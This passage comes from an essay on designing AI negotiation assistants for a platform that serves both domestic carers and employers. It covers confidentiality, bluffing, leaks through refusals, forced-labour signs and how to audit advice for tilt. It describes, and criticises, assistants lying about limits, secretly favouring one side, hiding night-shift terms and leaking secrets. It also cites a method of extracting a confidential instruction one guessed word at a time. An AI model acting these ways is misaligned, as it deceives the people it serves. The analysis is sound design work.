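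His worry about confidences is serious for a hiring platform. Both sides already have a reason to misstate their limits to a platform that proposes the midpoint. Favouring a weaker carer would give the family a stronger reason to do so, leaving the platform with worse information. If the family understates its ceiling by 300, it saves 150 at the midpoint, but 200 if the carer gets two-thirds of the range.

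But mediators affect the balance of power even when they try not to, as Mayer (2012) explains in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*. A mediator who stops one side from intimidating the other helps the weaker side, and one who stays passive may help the stronger. Mayer thinks complete neutrality is impossible but still worth aiming for. He also thinks Susskind expected too much, because mediators lack the power to guarantee a fair result.

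A platform has more of that power than a human mediator. It can decide which carers the family sees next and how many candidates the family loses by making a low offer. Mayer's reason for modesty therefore applies less to platforms, and Stulberg's question about who authorized them applies more. In the panel's published papers, Stulberg (2012) was still concerned with what separates a mediator from a bully or a philosopher king.

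Neutrality also doesn't protect someone with poor alternatives. Stulberg says part of a mediator's job is to be an "agent of reality" who tells people when they can't get what they demand and makes them reconsider how much power they have. If the carer asks for 2,100 with two days left on her room, an honest mediator may have to tell her that the family won't pay it.

The obvious precedent for a go-between in employment is labour mediation, where Susskind accepted that neutrality could work. A union represents the workers and makes the sides more equal before the mediator arrives, the law requires both sides to bargain, both fear a strike, and they will meet again in a few years. None of this is true for a carer negotiating alone. Her case involves fewer parties and simpler terms than a dispute over a dam, but it resembles such disputes in the respects that made Susskind want a more active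 mediator.

Mediators' codes lean towards Stulberg's view, but they set conditions that would be a problem for many platforms. *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, used in the United States, states that mediators can't personally ensure that people make free and informed choices, but should, where appropriate, tell them why it matters to consult other professionals. Mediators must not undermine the parties' right to decide for themselves in order to settle more cases or earn more. In Britain, the Civil Mediation Council's *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators Draft* (2026) requires a "clear, safe and balanced environment" for fully informed decisions, and full information about fees.

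The Council of Europe's rules for organizations that provide mediation are a closer match for a platform. They require these organizations to be independent and unbiased towards all disputants. Susskind thought the parties should ideally split a mediator's fee equally, and reported that mediators were very uncomfortable about charging only those who could afford it. A platform that earns all its revenue from employers can try to treat workers fairly, but it would have trouble meeting mediators' own standard of independence.

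### Neutrality above a minimum

Even Stulberg wouldn't help with every deal. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, he thought the mediator should press them on whether it was lawful, whether they would accept the same principle applied to everyone, whether their own members and the authorities would tolerate it, and whether it served their interests. If they still wanted it, the mediator could withdraw, but Stulberg regarded that as a personal moral decision, separate from the role of mediator.

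An operator runs the same software in thousands of negotiations, so it has to decide beforehand which deals its assistants won't help to close, rather than leave that decision to someone's conscience in the moment. This leads to a compromise between Stulberg and Susskind. Adults may make bargains that others think poor, but some protections shouldn't depend on how well a person bargains. The platform can list those protections in advance, without working out who is weaker in each case. It should refuse to help with a deal that violates them and stay neutral about everything else.

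For a live-in carer, the list might include lawful pay and hours, a safe place to sleep, possession of her own passport, written terms in a language she reads, and a day to think them over.

Contract law offers some support for helping the weaker party more. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. To start work, he had to click "I agree" twice on a contract of about 14 pages that he couldn't negotiate. One clause sent disputes to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands, at an upfront cost of US$14,500. Heller earned 400 to 600 Canadian dollars a week. In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the clause was unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce.

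The majority required both unequal bargaining power that leaves one side unable to adequately protect its interests when making the contract, and a resulting bargain that unduly benefits the stronger side or unduly harms the weaker. Heller didn't have to prove that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of him.

The judges also considered people so dependent on a deal that they would accept almost any terms, such as a ship's captain who needs rescuing at sea. Nearly any agreement improves such a person's position, so the judges thought courts should ask whether the stronger side has gained too much, for instance through a price far from the market rate. That seems a better test than how much the weaker side gained, which would make any wage look generous because the carer is desperate. The judges added that independent advice can help people understand a contract but might do nothing about their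 desperation, which is also the main weakness of equal advocacy.

However, unconscionability helps only in bad cases. If similar carers earn 2,100, a wage of 1,950 is 7% lower, and a court would be unlikely to intervene on that alone. A wage of 1,500, accepted by someone about to lose her home, would be 29% lower and much easier to challenge. Courts using this doctrine refuse to enforce unfair terms, but they don't try to give everyone the wage they would have got with better alternatives. *Heller* is therefore a better argument for minimum protections than for raising the wage from 1,950 to 2,100.

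Two judges disagreed with the majority's reasoning. Justice Brown would have struck the clause down because it denied Heller access to justice, and he complained that the majority had widened unconscionability without enough guidance on its limits. Justice Côté, in dissent, wanted the courts to respect the agreement to arbitrate. A platform can partly answer Brown's complaint by publishing its list, so families and carers know the limits before they start.

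The hard part is deciding whether the list should include a minimum wage above the legal one. A low minimum may change nothing, as when the law requires 1,700 and the equal split is already 1,950. A higher minimum may mean fewer hires. Suppose 800 families have one vacancy each, with wage ceilings spread evenly from 1,600 to 2,400, and 800 carers would all accept 1,500. If every pair splits its gains equally, all the carers find work, at an average wage of 1,750.

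If the platform then refuses to handle any job paying less than 1,800 a month, 200 families drop out. The 600 carers who are hired earn about 1,838 on average, but the other 200 have no job. The carers' combined gains over their reservation wages barely change, rising from 200,000 to 202,500 a month. In this example the minimum helps some carers and harms others who were just as badly off.

Real families might find more money, and carers who missed out might find something better than 1,500. But the families might also move to a platform without a minimum. A legal minimum wage covers the whole market, and legislators can weigh the lost jobs against the higher pay. An operator is badly placed to do either, so it should enforce the legal minimum and be reluctant to set its own.

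### Extra help for the weaker side

The case for going further is roughly this:

1. Much of the weaker side's disadvantage has nothing to do with the work.
2. Equal help lets that disadvantage lower the wage.
3. The platform can tell which side is weaker.
4. It can give that side more help without deceiving the other side or harming the person it wants to help.

It should therefore do so. The first two premises are often true, as the fall from 2,100 to 1,950 shows, but the argument's problems begin with the third.

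To find out who is weaker, the platform would need to know about the carer's savings, her visa and the date she has to leave her room, which are the facts that would hurt her most if they leaked. The platform would also make mistakes. The employer is sometimes the weaker party, and a rule that workers always need more help would then take money from the wrong person.

Even when the platform correctly judges that a carer is desperate, helping her can reveal this to the family. If only desperate carers get three extra days to answer an offer, a family that notices the extension learns that she is desperate. Any help that the other side can see should therefore go to everyone. That costs the platform more, but it still helps the weaker party more, because a carer who has never negotiated gets more out of a clear explanation than an agency does.

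The fourth premise depends on what the platform does. To raise a carer's pay from her reservation wage of 1,500 to 2,100, it would have to get her two-thirds of the range, as if her interests had twice the weight of the family's. It could do this by having the family's assistant quietly recommend higher offers. That would be a *tilt*, a systematic difference in how well the platform's advice serves each side. The family would be paying for advice that secretly worked against it, and the platform would be breaking any promise of loyalty it had made to the family. A good cause doesn't make this acceptable, because the family can't tell whether a platform is deceiving it for the carer's sake or for profit.

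Telling both sides that the assistant favors the weaker party would be honest, but families would then trust its advice less or go elsewhere. A reasonable test for any extra help is whether it would still work if both sides knew about it. Explaining a contract, rehearsing a difficult conversation and searching longer for other jobs all pass this test.

Searching for other jobs is probably the most valuable help, because it improves the alternatives themselves. If the platform finds her another family that will pay 2,000, the Nash solution rises from 1,950 to 2,200. Some bargaining theorists would predict a smaller effect, because the first family only has to match the rival offer. Even then she gets 2,000, and she no longer depends on one household for her room. The first family may dislike paying a platform that finds her a better offer, but it has no right to be the only employer she hears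 about.

Another objection to helping the weaker party more is that it can be paternalistic. The carer may have thought it over and decided that she wants 1,900 and a room tonight. An assistant that keeps urging her to hold out because carers in general deserve more is using her to pursue its operator's idea of justice. If holding out carries a high enough risk of losing the job, it is also poor advice. To respect her choice, the assistant must still tell her what similar jobs pay, because she can't sensibly decide to accept less than the going rate without knowing what it is.

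### What information does to pay

The best evidence that such information can change pay offers comes from Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers and other technology workers. Candidates state the salary they want, and employers see it before naming a salary in their first message. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, studied more than 110,000 candidates and 460,000 of these opening bids.

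Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, and employers bid 2.2% less for them. When Roussille compared women and men who had asked for the same amount, the gap in bids disappeared. This doesn't prove that asking for less caused the lower bids, because people who expect lower bids may ask for less.

A change to the website in mid-2018 provided a better test. Hired.com began filling in the salary box, which had been empty, with the median bid over the past year for candidates with the same job title, location and experience. Candidates could still type any figure. The site didn't tell employers about the change, so they had no other obvious reason to raise their bids then.

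Among software engineers in San Francisco, women then asked for 3.2% more and employers bid 2.6% more for them. Men's requests and employers' bids for men hardly changed, and the gender gaps in both requests and bids closed. The effects were largest among the most experienced candidates, whose gaps had been close to 5%. Candidates' requests didn't cluster at the suggested figure, which suggests they used it as information instead of just accepting the default.

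Women don't seem to have lost many opportunities, relative to men, by asking for more. The best estimate is that they received slightly more bids. Their chance of a final job offer also rose slightly relative to men's, though this estimate is less certain. The average chance was about 9%, and the data are compatible with a fall of 1.1 percentage points relative to men, or roughly an eighth of that average. Too few people were hired to show whether women's final salaries rose. Roussille's method also couldn't show whether the change affected the total number of bids on the site, so it doesn't answer the objection about fewer hires.

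The suggested figure took no account of education, and as a side effect, candidates with different qualifications began asking for more similar amounts. Other things equal, the premium that people with a bachelor's degree asked for fell from about 6% to 4%. A single benchmark can lead people with unusual skills to ask for too little.

Engineers on $120,000 are in a very different position from a live-in carer. On Hired.com, employers approach candidates, who often have several bids to compare. The site's information helped people who had been asking for less than employers would pay. It would do much less for a carer who already knows the going rate but can't afford to wait for a job that pays it.

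Laboratory studies that Roussille cites suggest that informing people works better than pushing them. In one by Rigdon, players divided $20. Women at first requested less than men, but they requested as much once they had learned what other players were demanding. Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund studied workers and firms dividing their joint earnings, and found that negotiating didn't help women and might have harmed them. A platform meant to help the carer should therefore favor showing her pay data over telling her to be bold.

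Pay transparency, which ranges from publishing average salaries to letting colleagues see one another's pay, is similarly promising. Roussille points to five recent field studies of how accurate pay information and transparency can correct workers' mistaken beliefs and narrow the gender pay gap. But the gap can also narrow because men's pay grows more slowly, which doesn't raise anyone's pay.

Pay transparency can even make an employer less willing to offer more. Suppose a care company pays ten carers 1,900 a month each and is considering 2,100 for a new one. If pay is secret, the extra 200 costs the company only 200 a month. If the other ten find out and get the same raise, it costs 2,200. The company may then refuse to pay the newcomer the extra 200, which they would have got if pay were secret. A family hiring only one carer doesn't have this problem. For larger employers, showing candidates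 the typical market wage should discourage higher offers less than revealing what each colleague earns.

Market figures are also risky because the platform chooses them. On Hired.com, asking for 1% more led to bids about 0.9% higher, and those bids went into the next median. The wages a platform reports can therefore influence the wages it later collects. Susskind's concern about precedents applies literally here. If many carers accept 1,950 because they need a room, their pay lowers the benchmark for carers who don't need one.

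Even a small effect on each person adds up to a large sum. A 2.6% change in monthly pay of 2,100 is about 55 a month, or some 13 million a year for 20,000 carers. Nobody has shown that setting a benchmark too low would reduce pay as much as Hired.com's benchmark raised women's bids, but an operator that mainly wants to please employers would have a reason to try it.

The platform should share pay data with the carer, because withholding it would leave the carer knowing less than the agency. It should publish how it calculates its pay figure, compare that figure with official statistics where they exist, and show the usual range as well as the middle figure. The family should see the same numbers, so that both sides can use them in the negotiation without having to trust the platform's view of what the wage ought to be.

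## What should the assistant say to the employer, the agency and the worker?

Even a family that has seen what other live-in carers earn will ask its assistant what this one would accept. The carer will ask her assistant about the family's budget. A less scrupulous agency may ask for help keeping the carer's passport. These requests will recur, so an operator can work out good replies in advance.

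### When one side asks for the other's limit

Suppose the family asks its assistant for the lowest pay the carer would accept. The assistant could reply, "I can't see what she tells her own assistant, and I wouldn't pass it on if I could. Similar jobs here pay 1,900 to 2,300 a month. If you make an offer, she'll answer it." The claim that it can't see what she says is true only if the platform keeps her record from the family's assistant. If the operator uses a shared database, the assistant would have to leave that claim out.

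"She'd take 1,800" is a bad reply because it reveals what the worker would accept, and "She'd probably say yes to 1,900" is just as bad if it is based on her record. "She won't go below 2,100" keeps her secret, but it is false.

The carer should get the same treatment when she asks what the family's upper limit is, because the platform has promised secrecy to the family too. Her assistant can still help by saying, "I can't see their budget, but 1,900 is at the bottom of the usual range, so you could ask for 2,100." This advice is sound if it is based on market pay, but it would leak confidential information if the assistant wrote it after reading 2,400 in the family's record.

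Withholding a limit differs from lying about one because a family that gets no answer knows something is missing and can allow for that. An invented limit would make the family think it had the answer. So the carer's assistant may write "She's asking for 2,100" if she is, but not "2,100 is the least she'd accept".

OpenAI ranks the options for its own models from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information. So it would rather have a model lie than reveal a secret, though only as a last resort and mainly for material that higher-ranking instructions explicitly mark as confidential. A platform doesn't need to bluff about pay, even if it takes this ranking as permission, because it can protect the carer's limit by giving everyone the same refusal.

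The assistant shouldn't bluff, even if bluffing is a normal part of bargaining. The American Bar Association's commentary on its Rule 4.1 says that people don't ordinarily take a lawyer's statement of what a client would settle for as a statement of material fact. Lawyers know that convention and discount what they hear, but a family chatting with a friendly assistant may not. A bluff can also prevent a deal that both sides want. And the platform has more to lose than a lawyer, because a family that catches it bluffing about pay has reason to doubt what it says about references.

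OpenAI's rules let a user tell the assistant to bluff, so the operator has to ban bluffing itself. If the family can pay more than 1,950, its assistant could then draft "We can offer 1,950" but not "1,950 is the most we can pay".

### Refusals that give the answer away

If the family asks whether the carer has to leave her room soon and the assistant replies, "I can't discuss her housing problem", it has answered the question. Li and Shi count even "I can neither confirm nor deny" as a leak, because it suggests there is something to hide.

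That standard is hard to meet. In a sample conversation that Li and Shi present as a success, a buyer asks for the lowest price a seller would take, and the assistant says it can't share "the seller's minimum". By their own criteria for that scenario, an assistant fails if it admits that a minimum exists. The slip seems harmless because every seller has a lowest price. Naming the subject does the most damage when having a secret about it is unusual, as with a carer's visa problem or a date by which she must move out.

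Suppose 10 carers in 100 have to move out by a certain date. If the assistant tells families that the other 90 have no deadline but refuses to answer about these 10, every refusal means the carer has one. If it also refuses to answer about 5 of the 90 as a precaution, a refusal still means a 67% chance of a deadline. If it gives the same reply about all 100, the family's estimate stays at 10%.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a model that has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If someone asks whether it recognizes the phrase "Never use the word", a refusal confirms the guess, because the model would have no reason to refuse a wrong one. The questioner could recover the whole instruction by guessing one word at a time. A family could narrow down the carer's minimum in the same way, or through repeated pay searches.

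The operator should therefore decide which subjects the assistant won't discuss, rather than let the model judge each answer. On pay limits, health, housing and deadlines, the assistant would give every family the same reply about every carer. On driving, first aid and start dates, it would answer from the profile that the carer has approved. Exceptions weaken this rule, because if carers with no deadline let their assistants say so, families will infer that the others probably have one.

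### Who else the assistant works for

At some point the carer may ask whether the platform also advises the family, and who can read her chat. A good reply would be something like this:

"Yes. The company that runs me also runs the family's assistant, and the family pays the company a fee if you take this job. The family can see your profile but not this chat. Our safety staff can read the chat if someone reports a problem."

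"This chat is completely private, and I'm only here for you" is a bad reply, even if kindly meant, and so is refusing to discuss how the platform works. Who pays an adviser is certainly consequential to the person being advised, and OpenAI wants its models by default to be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Operators can still keep the wording of their instructions private.

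The model can't inspect the company's databases, so the operator has to supply these facts and keep them current. If the operator hasn't, the honest reply is "I don't know who can read this, so it's safer not to type anything you wouldn't want the family to see."

The carer should get this information in the first message, and again just before the assistant asks about her minimum pay, because even a good answer comes too late if she has already typed 1,800. The family should get equivalent information.

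### The fee, the passport and the hidden night shifts

The agency asks its assistant for one clause charging the carer 3,000 for finding her the job and another letting the agency hold her passport until she has paid. The assistant should decline both and offer something better: "I can't draft those, but I can write a contract in which the family pays your fee. For the right-to-work check, you can look at her passport, copy it and give it straight back."

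A bad reply would call the fee a "training deposit" and the passport clause "document safekeeping". A bare "I can't help with that" is also poor, because the agency has legitimate aims in getting its money and checking her papers. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline, then offer to help appeal the decision or contact the billing department. OpenAI also tells its models not to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, so the assistant doesn't need to question the agency about its intentions.

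Some countries ban these fees and others allow them, but in either case they can act as a penalty for leaving. Suppose the carer repays the 3,000 at 250 a month and owes the balance at once if she leaves. After two months, quitting would cost her 2,500, more than her monthly pay of 2,100. Even if she could pay, she'd struggle to take another job without her passport.

The family's request is milder. The family wants the carer on call five nights a week and asks for wording that she won't notice. The assistant shouldn't write "The carer will provide flexible support as reasonably required", which would hide the night duty. It could reply, "I'll write that she is on call from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., five nights a week, so that it's clear. Would you like to offer extra pay for that?"

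At 2,100 a month, a 40-hour week pays about 12.10 an hour. With 40 more hours on call, she would earn about 6.05 for each hour she has to be in the house. She might accept that rate, but she can't agree to it if she doesn't know about it.

The family may keep its budget secret because what each side would accept is private, but both sides are entitled to know what the deal contains. As with bluffing, a user can override OpenAI's honesty default, so the operator needs its own rule against deliberately wording terms so that the other side overlooks them.

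### A contract the worker has misread

The carer is about to sign for 2,100 a month and mistakenly believes the room is free. Her assistant should stop her and say, "Clause 7 lets the family take 350 a month for your room and meals, so you'd get 1,750. You told me you need at least 1,800. Shall I ask them to change it?"

The assistant should quote the clause to the worker in her own language and let her check it, because the assistant may have misread it. Congratulating her and offering to open the signature page would be a terrible reply. Telling her not to sign because the deal is illegal would be nearly as bad if the assistant isn't sure. She may still want the job at 1,750. OpenAI wants its models to leave big life decisions to the user, but she needs the right number to make this one properly.

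The case is harder when the family's assistant spots the mistake, perhaps because the carer has written to the family to say how pleased she is about the free room. The assistant should tell the family that she has misread the contract, offer to draft a correction, and not help complete the deal until someone has corrected the mistake with her. One could object that the assistant works for the family and owes her nothing, but telling her what clause 7 contains is different from advising her whether to accept it. Correcting the mistake probably helps the family too, since a carer who discovers the deduction on her first payday may well leave.

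### What to tell people without being asked

Either side's assistant should give public information to anyone who asks, including the other party. That covers the minimum wage, the limits on working hours, typical pay, who may charge recruitment fees, the right to keep one's own passport and where to get free advice. Li and Shi test for this kind of openness with a baker who is happy to share a sourdough recipe with a colleague who wants it. An assistant fails if it refuses, sends the colleague to a website or adds needless warnings.

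When to volunteer such facts is harder to decide. An assistant that comments on every clause will soon teach people to ignore it. OpenAI has a useful example about a cook who walks away from a lit stove while on video. The model should say nothing at first, and speak up when it sees dark smoke. In hiring, the equivalent of smoke might be:

- an offer below the legal minimum or far below typical pay;
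- a question that shows a mistaken belief about the law;
- a step that is hard to undo, such as signing, paying a fee, handing over a passport or travelling to the job.

This applies to the family as well. If it wants to offer 1,500 and the legal minimum is 1,700, its assistant should say that the offer is below the minimum before drafting anything.

On legal questions, OpenAI wants its models to inform people but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. When a user on video asks about his knife grip, however, OpenAI counts only recommending a professional as a failure. Likewise, the assistant should do more than tell people to see a lawyer. It should state the rule, link to an official source and name someone who can confirm it. It must also check that the rule applies to the worker, because some countries exclude domestic workers from parts of their labour law.

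### Signs of forced labour

The International Labour Organization (ILO) publishes eleven indicators of forced labour and explains each one in *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook for employers. In its original booklet on the indicators, the ILO called them "clues" and quoted a 1930 convention that defines forced labour as work that someone exacts under "the menace of any penalty" from a person who hasn't offered it voluntarily.

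| Indicator | How it might appear in the carer's case |
|---|---|
| Restriction of movement | The family locks her in at night |
| Abuse of vulnerability | The agency adds unpaid hours because her visa depends on the job |
| Deception | The job or the pay isn't what the agency promised |
| Withholding of wages | The family holds back her pay so that she can't leave |
| Isolation | The family takes her phone |
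| Physical and sexual violence | Someone hits her or threatens her relatives |
| Intimidation and threats | The agency says it will report her to immigration if she complains |
| Retention of identity documents | The agency keeps her passport |
| Debt bondage | She has to keep working to pay off a recruitment debt |
| Excessive overtime | She is on call day and night with no day off |
| Abusive living and working conditions | She sleeps on the kitchen floor |

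*The ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update*, by the commercial auditing firm Intertek, says the ILO's latest revision counts language barriers, unclear terms and repeated contract changes as deception. Hiding the night shifts could therefore be an indicator of forced labour.

None of these signs proves forced labour. The ILO requires both involuntary work, meaning work without free and informed consent, and coercion that stops the person from refusing or leaving. A family might lock the front door because the father has dementia and wanders, which is reasonable if the carer has a key. The carer also isn't a victim just because she needs a room and a visa. Under the ILO's indicator, the employer must intentionally take advantage of her position.

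A crude filter would therefore flag many ordinary live-in jobs. The ILO estimates that 3.5 people in every thousand are in forced labour and that the risk is three times as high for migrant workers as for other workers, so 1% is a plausible rough guess for migrant carers. That would be 200 people among 20,000 carers. If a filter caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other carers, it would flag 160 real cases and 990 false ones. Only about one alert in seven would be right, which is enough to justify follow-up by a trained person but not an accusation.

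The ILO also warns that documents alone are not enough, and that investigators should compare them with what they see at the workplace and what workers tell them. An assistant has only documents and chat, and while arranging a job it can see little beyond the fee, the passport and the promises. Abuses such as withholding wages or taking away a phone happen later, so the platform should contact the carer again after a few weeks and first ask whether it's safe for her to talk.

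If she tells her assistant that the agency has her passport and that it says she owes 3,000, the assistant might reply, "They shouldn't keep your passport, and you can ask for it back. Holding it over a debt can be a sign of forced labour, though I can't tell from here whether this is. Would you like me to put you in touch with someone independent of the agency?" Telling her to sort it out with the agency would be bad, and asking the agency for its side would be worse, because that would reveal she had complained.

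Reporting the case without asking the carer could also hurt her. The ILO notes that workers without their documents may fear deportation if they go to the authorities. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user is frightened of someone lingering outside the house. OpenAI says the model should explain how to call for help, but that contacting the police on the user's behalf would be overstepping. If the carer is in immediate danger and can't answer, a trained member of staff should decide whether to report.

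OpenAI says its models should never facilitate forced labour or human trafficking, but this rule against helping an abuser doesn't require them to warn the victim. OpenAI gives its rules on protecting confidences and preventing imminent harm the same top rank, and tells models to default to inaction when two such rules conflict. If the family confided that the father had struck his last carer, a model following those rules might well keep that from the new carer.

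The platform can avoid most of that conflict by telling families at the outset that it won't keep serious risks of injury secret, because a family that goes ahead on those terms has authorized it to warn the carer. Some families will then keep quiet and the carer will get no warning from them, which is a real loss. But promising secrecy wouldn't protect her either, because the platform couldn't act on what families told it.

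### When to stop acting for one side

When a client makes a bad request, the platform should usually refuse that task but keep working for the client. The agency, for example, may not know that it shouldn't keep passports. If it insists after an explanation, or goes ahead anyway, the platform should stop acting for it. The platform should also stop acting for the family if the family has used its assistant to tell the carer something false and won't let anyone correct it.

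A leak is different because the client may have done nothing wrong. If the carer's 1,800 figure reaches the family's assistant, the platform should stop advising either side on pay, tell the carer what happened and send both to outside advisers. Promising to ignore the number would not be enough.

If the platform withdraws to protect a carer the evening before she signs, it can leave her worse off than if she had never had an adviser. It should give her a copy of her chats and the name of a free, independent adviser, and ask the family to give her a few more days before signing. A human should also take over when she doesn't seem to understand the contract, even in her own language, or when someone else appears to be typing for her.

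The other side usually needs only a short notice, such as "We're no longer assisting the agency with this placement. Please get independent advice before you sign anything." The notice gives no reason, and if the platform uses the same wording when a client hasn't paid its bill, the carer can't infer much from it. The platform should say more in two cases. If it passed on something false, it should withdraw the statement, for example by writing "Please disregard what we told you on Tuesday about the last carer." American lawyers sometimes have to do this when they drop a client whose fraud they have unwittingly helped. If someone may get hurt, the notice should describe the danger.

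The carer needs to know that nobody may keep her passport, even if the agency's request to keep it was confidential. The platform can tell every carer this before she signs a contract, which protects her without revealing what this agency asked for. Telling only the carers whose agencies had asked would reveal the request.

### Where the four positions differ

Equal advocacy, neutral mediation, neutrality above a minimum and extra help for the weaker side lead to the same reply in most of these cases. Under all four, the assistant keeps each side's limit secret, doesn't invent limits, admits who runs it, shares public information, corrects a misread contract and refuses to help with the passport or the hidden night shifts. They differ when a request is lawful and honest but may leave the carer worse off.

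| Position | The carer asks, "Should I take 1,900?" | The agency wants to charge her a fee where the law allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal advocates | "I'd ask for 2,100, but you need a room by Saturday, so don't let 1,900 slip away." | The agency's assistant drafts it clearly, and hers advises her to object |
| Neutral go-between | "Similar jobs pay 1,900 to 2,300. What matters more to you, the pay or the date?" | The mediator explains the cost to her and asks whether she accepts it |
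| Neutral above a minimum | The go-between's reply, once the assistant has checked that the pay and hours are lawful | The assistant declines if the platform's published list rules out such fees |
| Extra help for the weaker side | The advocate's reply, plus "Two other families need someone this week. Shall I ask them first?" | The assistant declines and shows her agencies that don't charge |

The advocate's reply to the first question is the most useful to the worker if the assistant really is on her side. If it isn't, the go-between's reply is safer, because she can check a pay range more easily than a recommendation. The ILO's position that workers should pay no recruitment costs is a reason to refuse the fee even where the law doesn't address it. A debt to the agency would also make it harder for her to leave a bad job.

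A mediator that has collected both sides' limits can't truthfully say that it doesn't know what the carer would take, so it has to say that it won't tell. Even "It's worth talking a bit longer" reveals that the limits overlap if the mediator says it only when they do. Both sides should therefore agree beforehand that the mediator may tell them whether a deal is possible, and nothing more about their limits.

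## How can an auditor tell whether the advice favours one side?

The carer can't check whether the family is getting better advice than she is, because she sees only her own side of the conversation. The platform could ask users whether it treated them fairly, but people seem to be poor judges of how well an AI agent has bargained for them.

### Why satisfaction surveys miss it

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each employee, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent and gave each person $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could step in once trading began.

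Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the runs used different models, or which run was real. The real run, after which people handed over the goods, was all-Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

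For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

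Hardly any of this appeared in the survey. Participants rated deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. They could compare all four sets of results when they chose, but a carer sees only one negotiation.

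The experiment doesn't prove that people notice nothing. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the stronger model's results could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. Averaging scores on the fairness scale can also cancel out complaints from opposite sides of a deal. The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, and at least one worried about looking like a haggler. Anthropic also warns that the price differences may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. People would presumably look more closely at their wages than at the price of a second-hand bike, but they still wouldn't know what a better adviser would have got.

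Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. A platform that gives employers a better model probably can't make up for that by telling the worker's assistant to be tougher.

### Other unequal negotiations

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled over cars, electronics and homes, each playing both buyer and seller against every other model. Stronger models generally did better in both roles, and within one family of models, larger models bargained better. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than in negotiations between equally capable agents. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. If a weaker assistant cost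 the carer 2% of 2,100 a month, she would lose about 500 a year.

The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Two sides using the same model may therefore not benefit equally. It is hard to predict which side would benefit more in hiring. The worker is the seller, but the sellers in this experiment also knew the wholesale cost, and in hiring the employer usually has the extra information.

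Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers' agents with large budgets compromised more readily, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price. If a carer tells her assistant that she would accept 1,800, it might likewise settle too soon. An auditor should therefore vary each client's limit and check whether the assistant bargains less hard when the limit leaves more room to compromise.

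The user's background may also affect the advice. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's demographic characteristics and the way they prompt their agents affect how well the agents perform. An auditor can test these two influences separately. She first gives the carer's assistant the same conversation several times, changing only the carer's stated sex, age or country of birth, and compares the pay it advises the carer to ask for. She then keeps those details fixed and changes how the carer writes, for instance from confident messages to short, hesitant ones in a second language.

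Suppose the assistant tells a man to ask for 2,250 and a woman with the same record to ask for 2,180. This gap could arise unintentionally if the platform learns from past requests, since women on Hired.com asked for less than men with comparable résumés. The platform could end this unequal treatment of the two workers by telling both to ask for 2,180. That would satisfy a discrimination auditor but leave workers as a group worse off against employers.

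### Measuring tilt

To measure tilt between the two sides, the auditor needs a standard to measure it from. The simplest is an independent estimate of the market wage. If *b* is that benchmark, *a* is what the platform tells the worker to ask for and *o* is what it tells the employer to offer, then

tilt = (*a* − *b*) − (*b* − *o*) = *a* + *o* − 2*b*

Suppose the market wage is 2,100, and the platform tells the carer to ask for 2,250 and the family to offer 2,000. The carer's figure is 150 above the market wage and the family's is 100 below it, so the tilt is 50 in the carer's favour. A negative tilt would favour the family.

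The benchmark appears twice in this formula, so any error in it is doubled. If the market wage is really 2,125, the tilt disappears, and at 2,150 the same advice favours the family by 50. Nobody knows the market wage for live-in carers that precisely, so the auditor should report the tilt for a range of plausible benchmarks and be cautious about small results. She can be more confident about how the tilt changes if she tests the same jobs before and after a software update, because the benchmark error is the same in both measurements and cancels out.

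The auditor also has to get the benchmark from a source other than the platform. Suppose the true market wage is 2,100, but the platform puts it at 2,000 and tells the carer to ask for 2,100 and the family to offer 1,900. The advice looks balanced against the platform's figure, because each side's number is 100 in its own favour. In fact, the carer is asking for only the market wage, while the family is offering 200 less.

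Opening figures don't determine the final wage, so the auditor should also let simulated negotiations run to the end. She invents both sides, so she knows the carer's reservation wage *r* and the family's ceiling *c*, and can calculate the carer's share of the range of possible agreement at any wage *m*:

share = (*m* − *r*) / (*c* − *r*)

With limits of 1,800 and 2,400, a wage of 2,050 gives her 42%.

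The auditor also has to count failed negotiations. Suppose one version of the carer's assistant closes 90 deals in 100 at 2,100, and a version that bargains harder closes 60 at 2,200. The second version raises her share in completed deals from 50% to 67%, but it lowers her average gain over all 100 attempts from 270 a month to 240.

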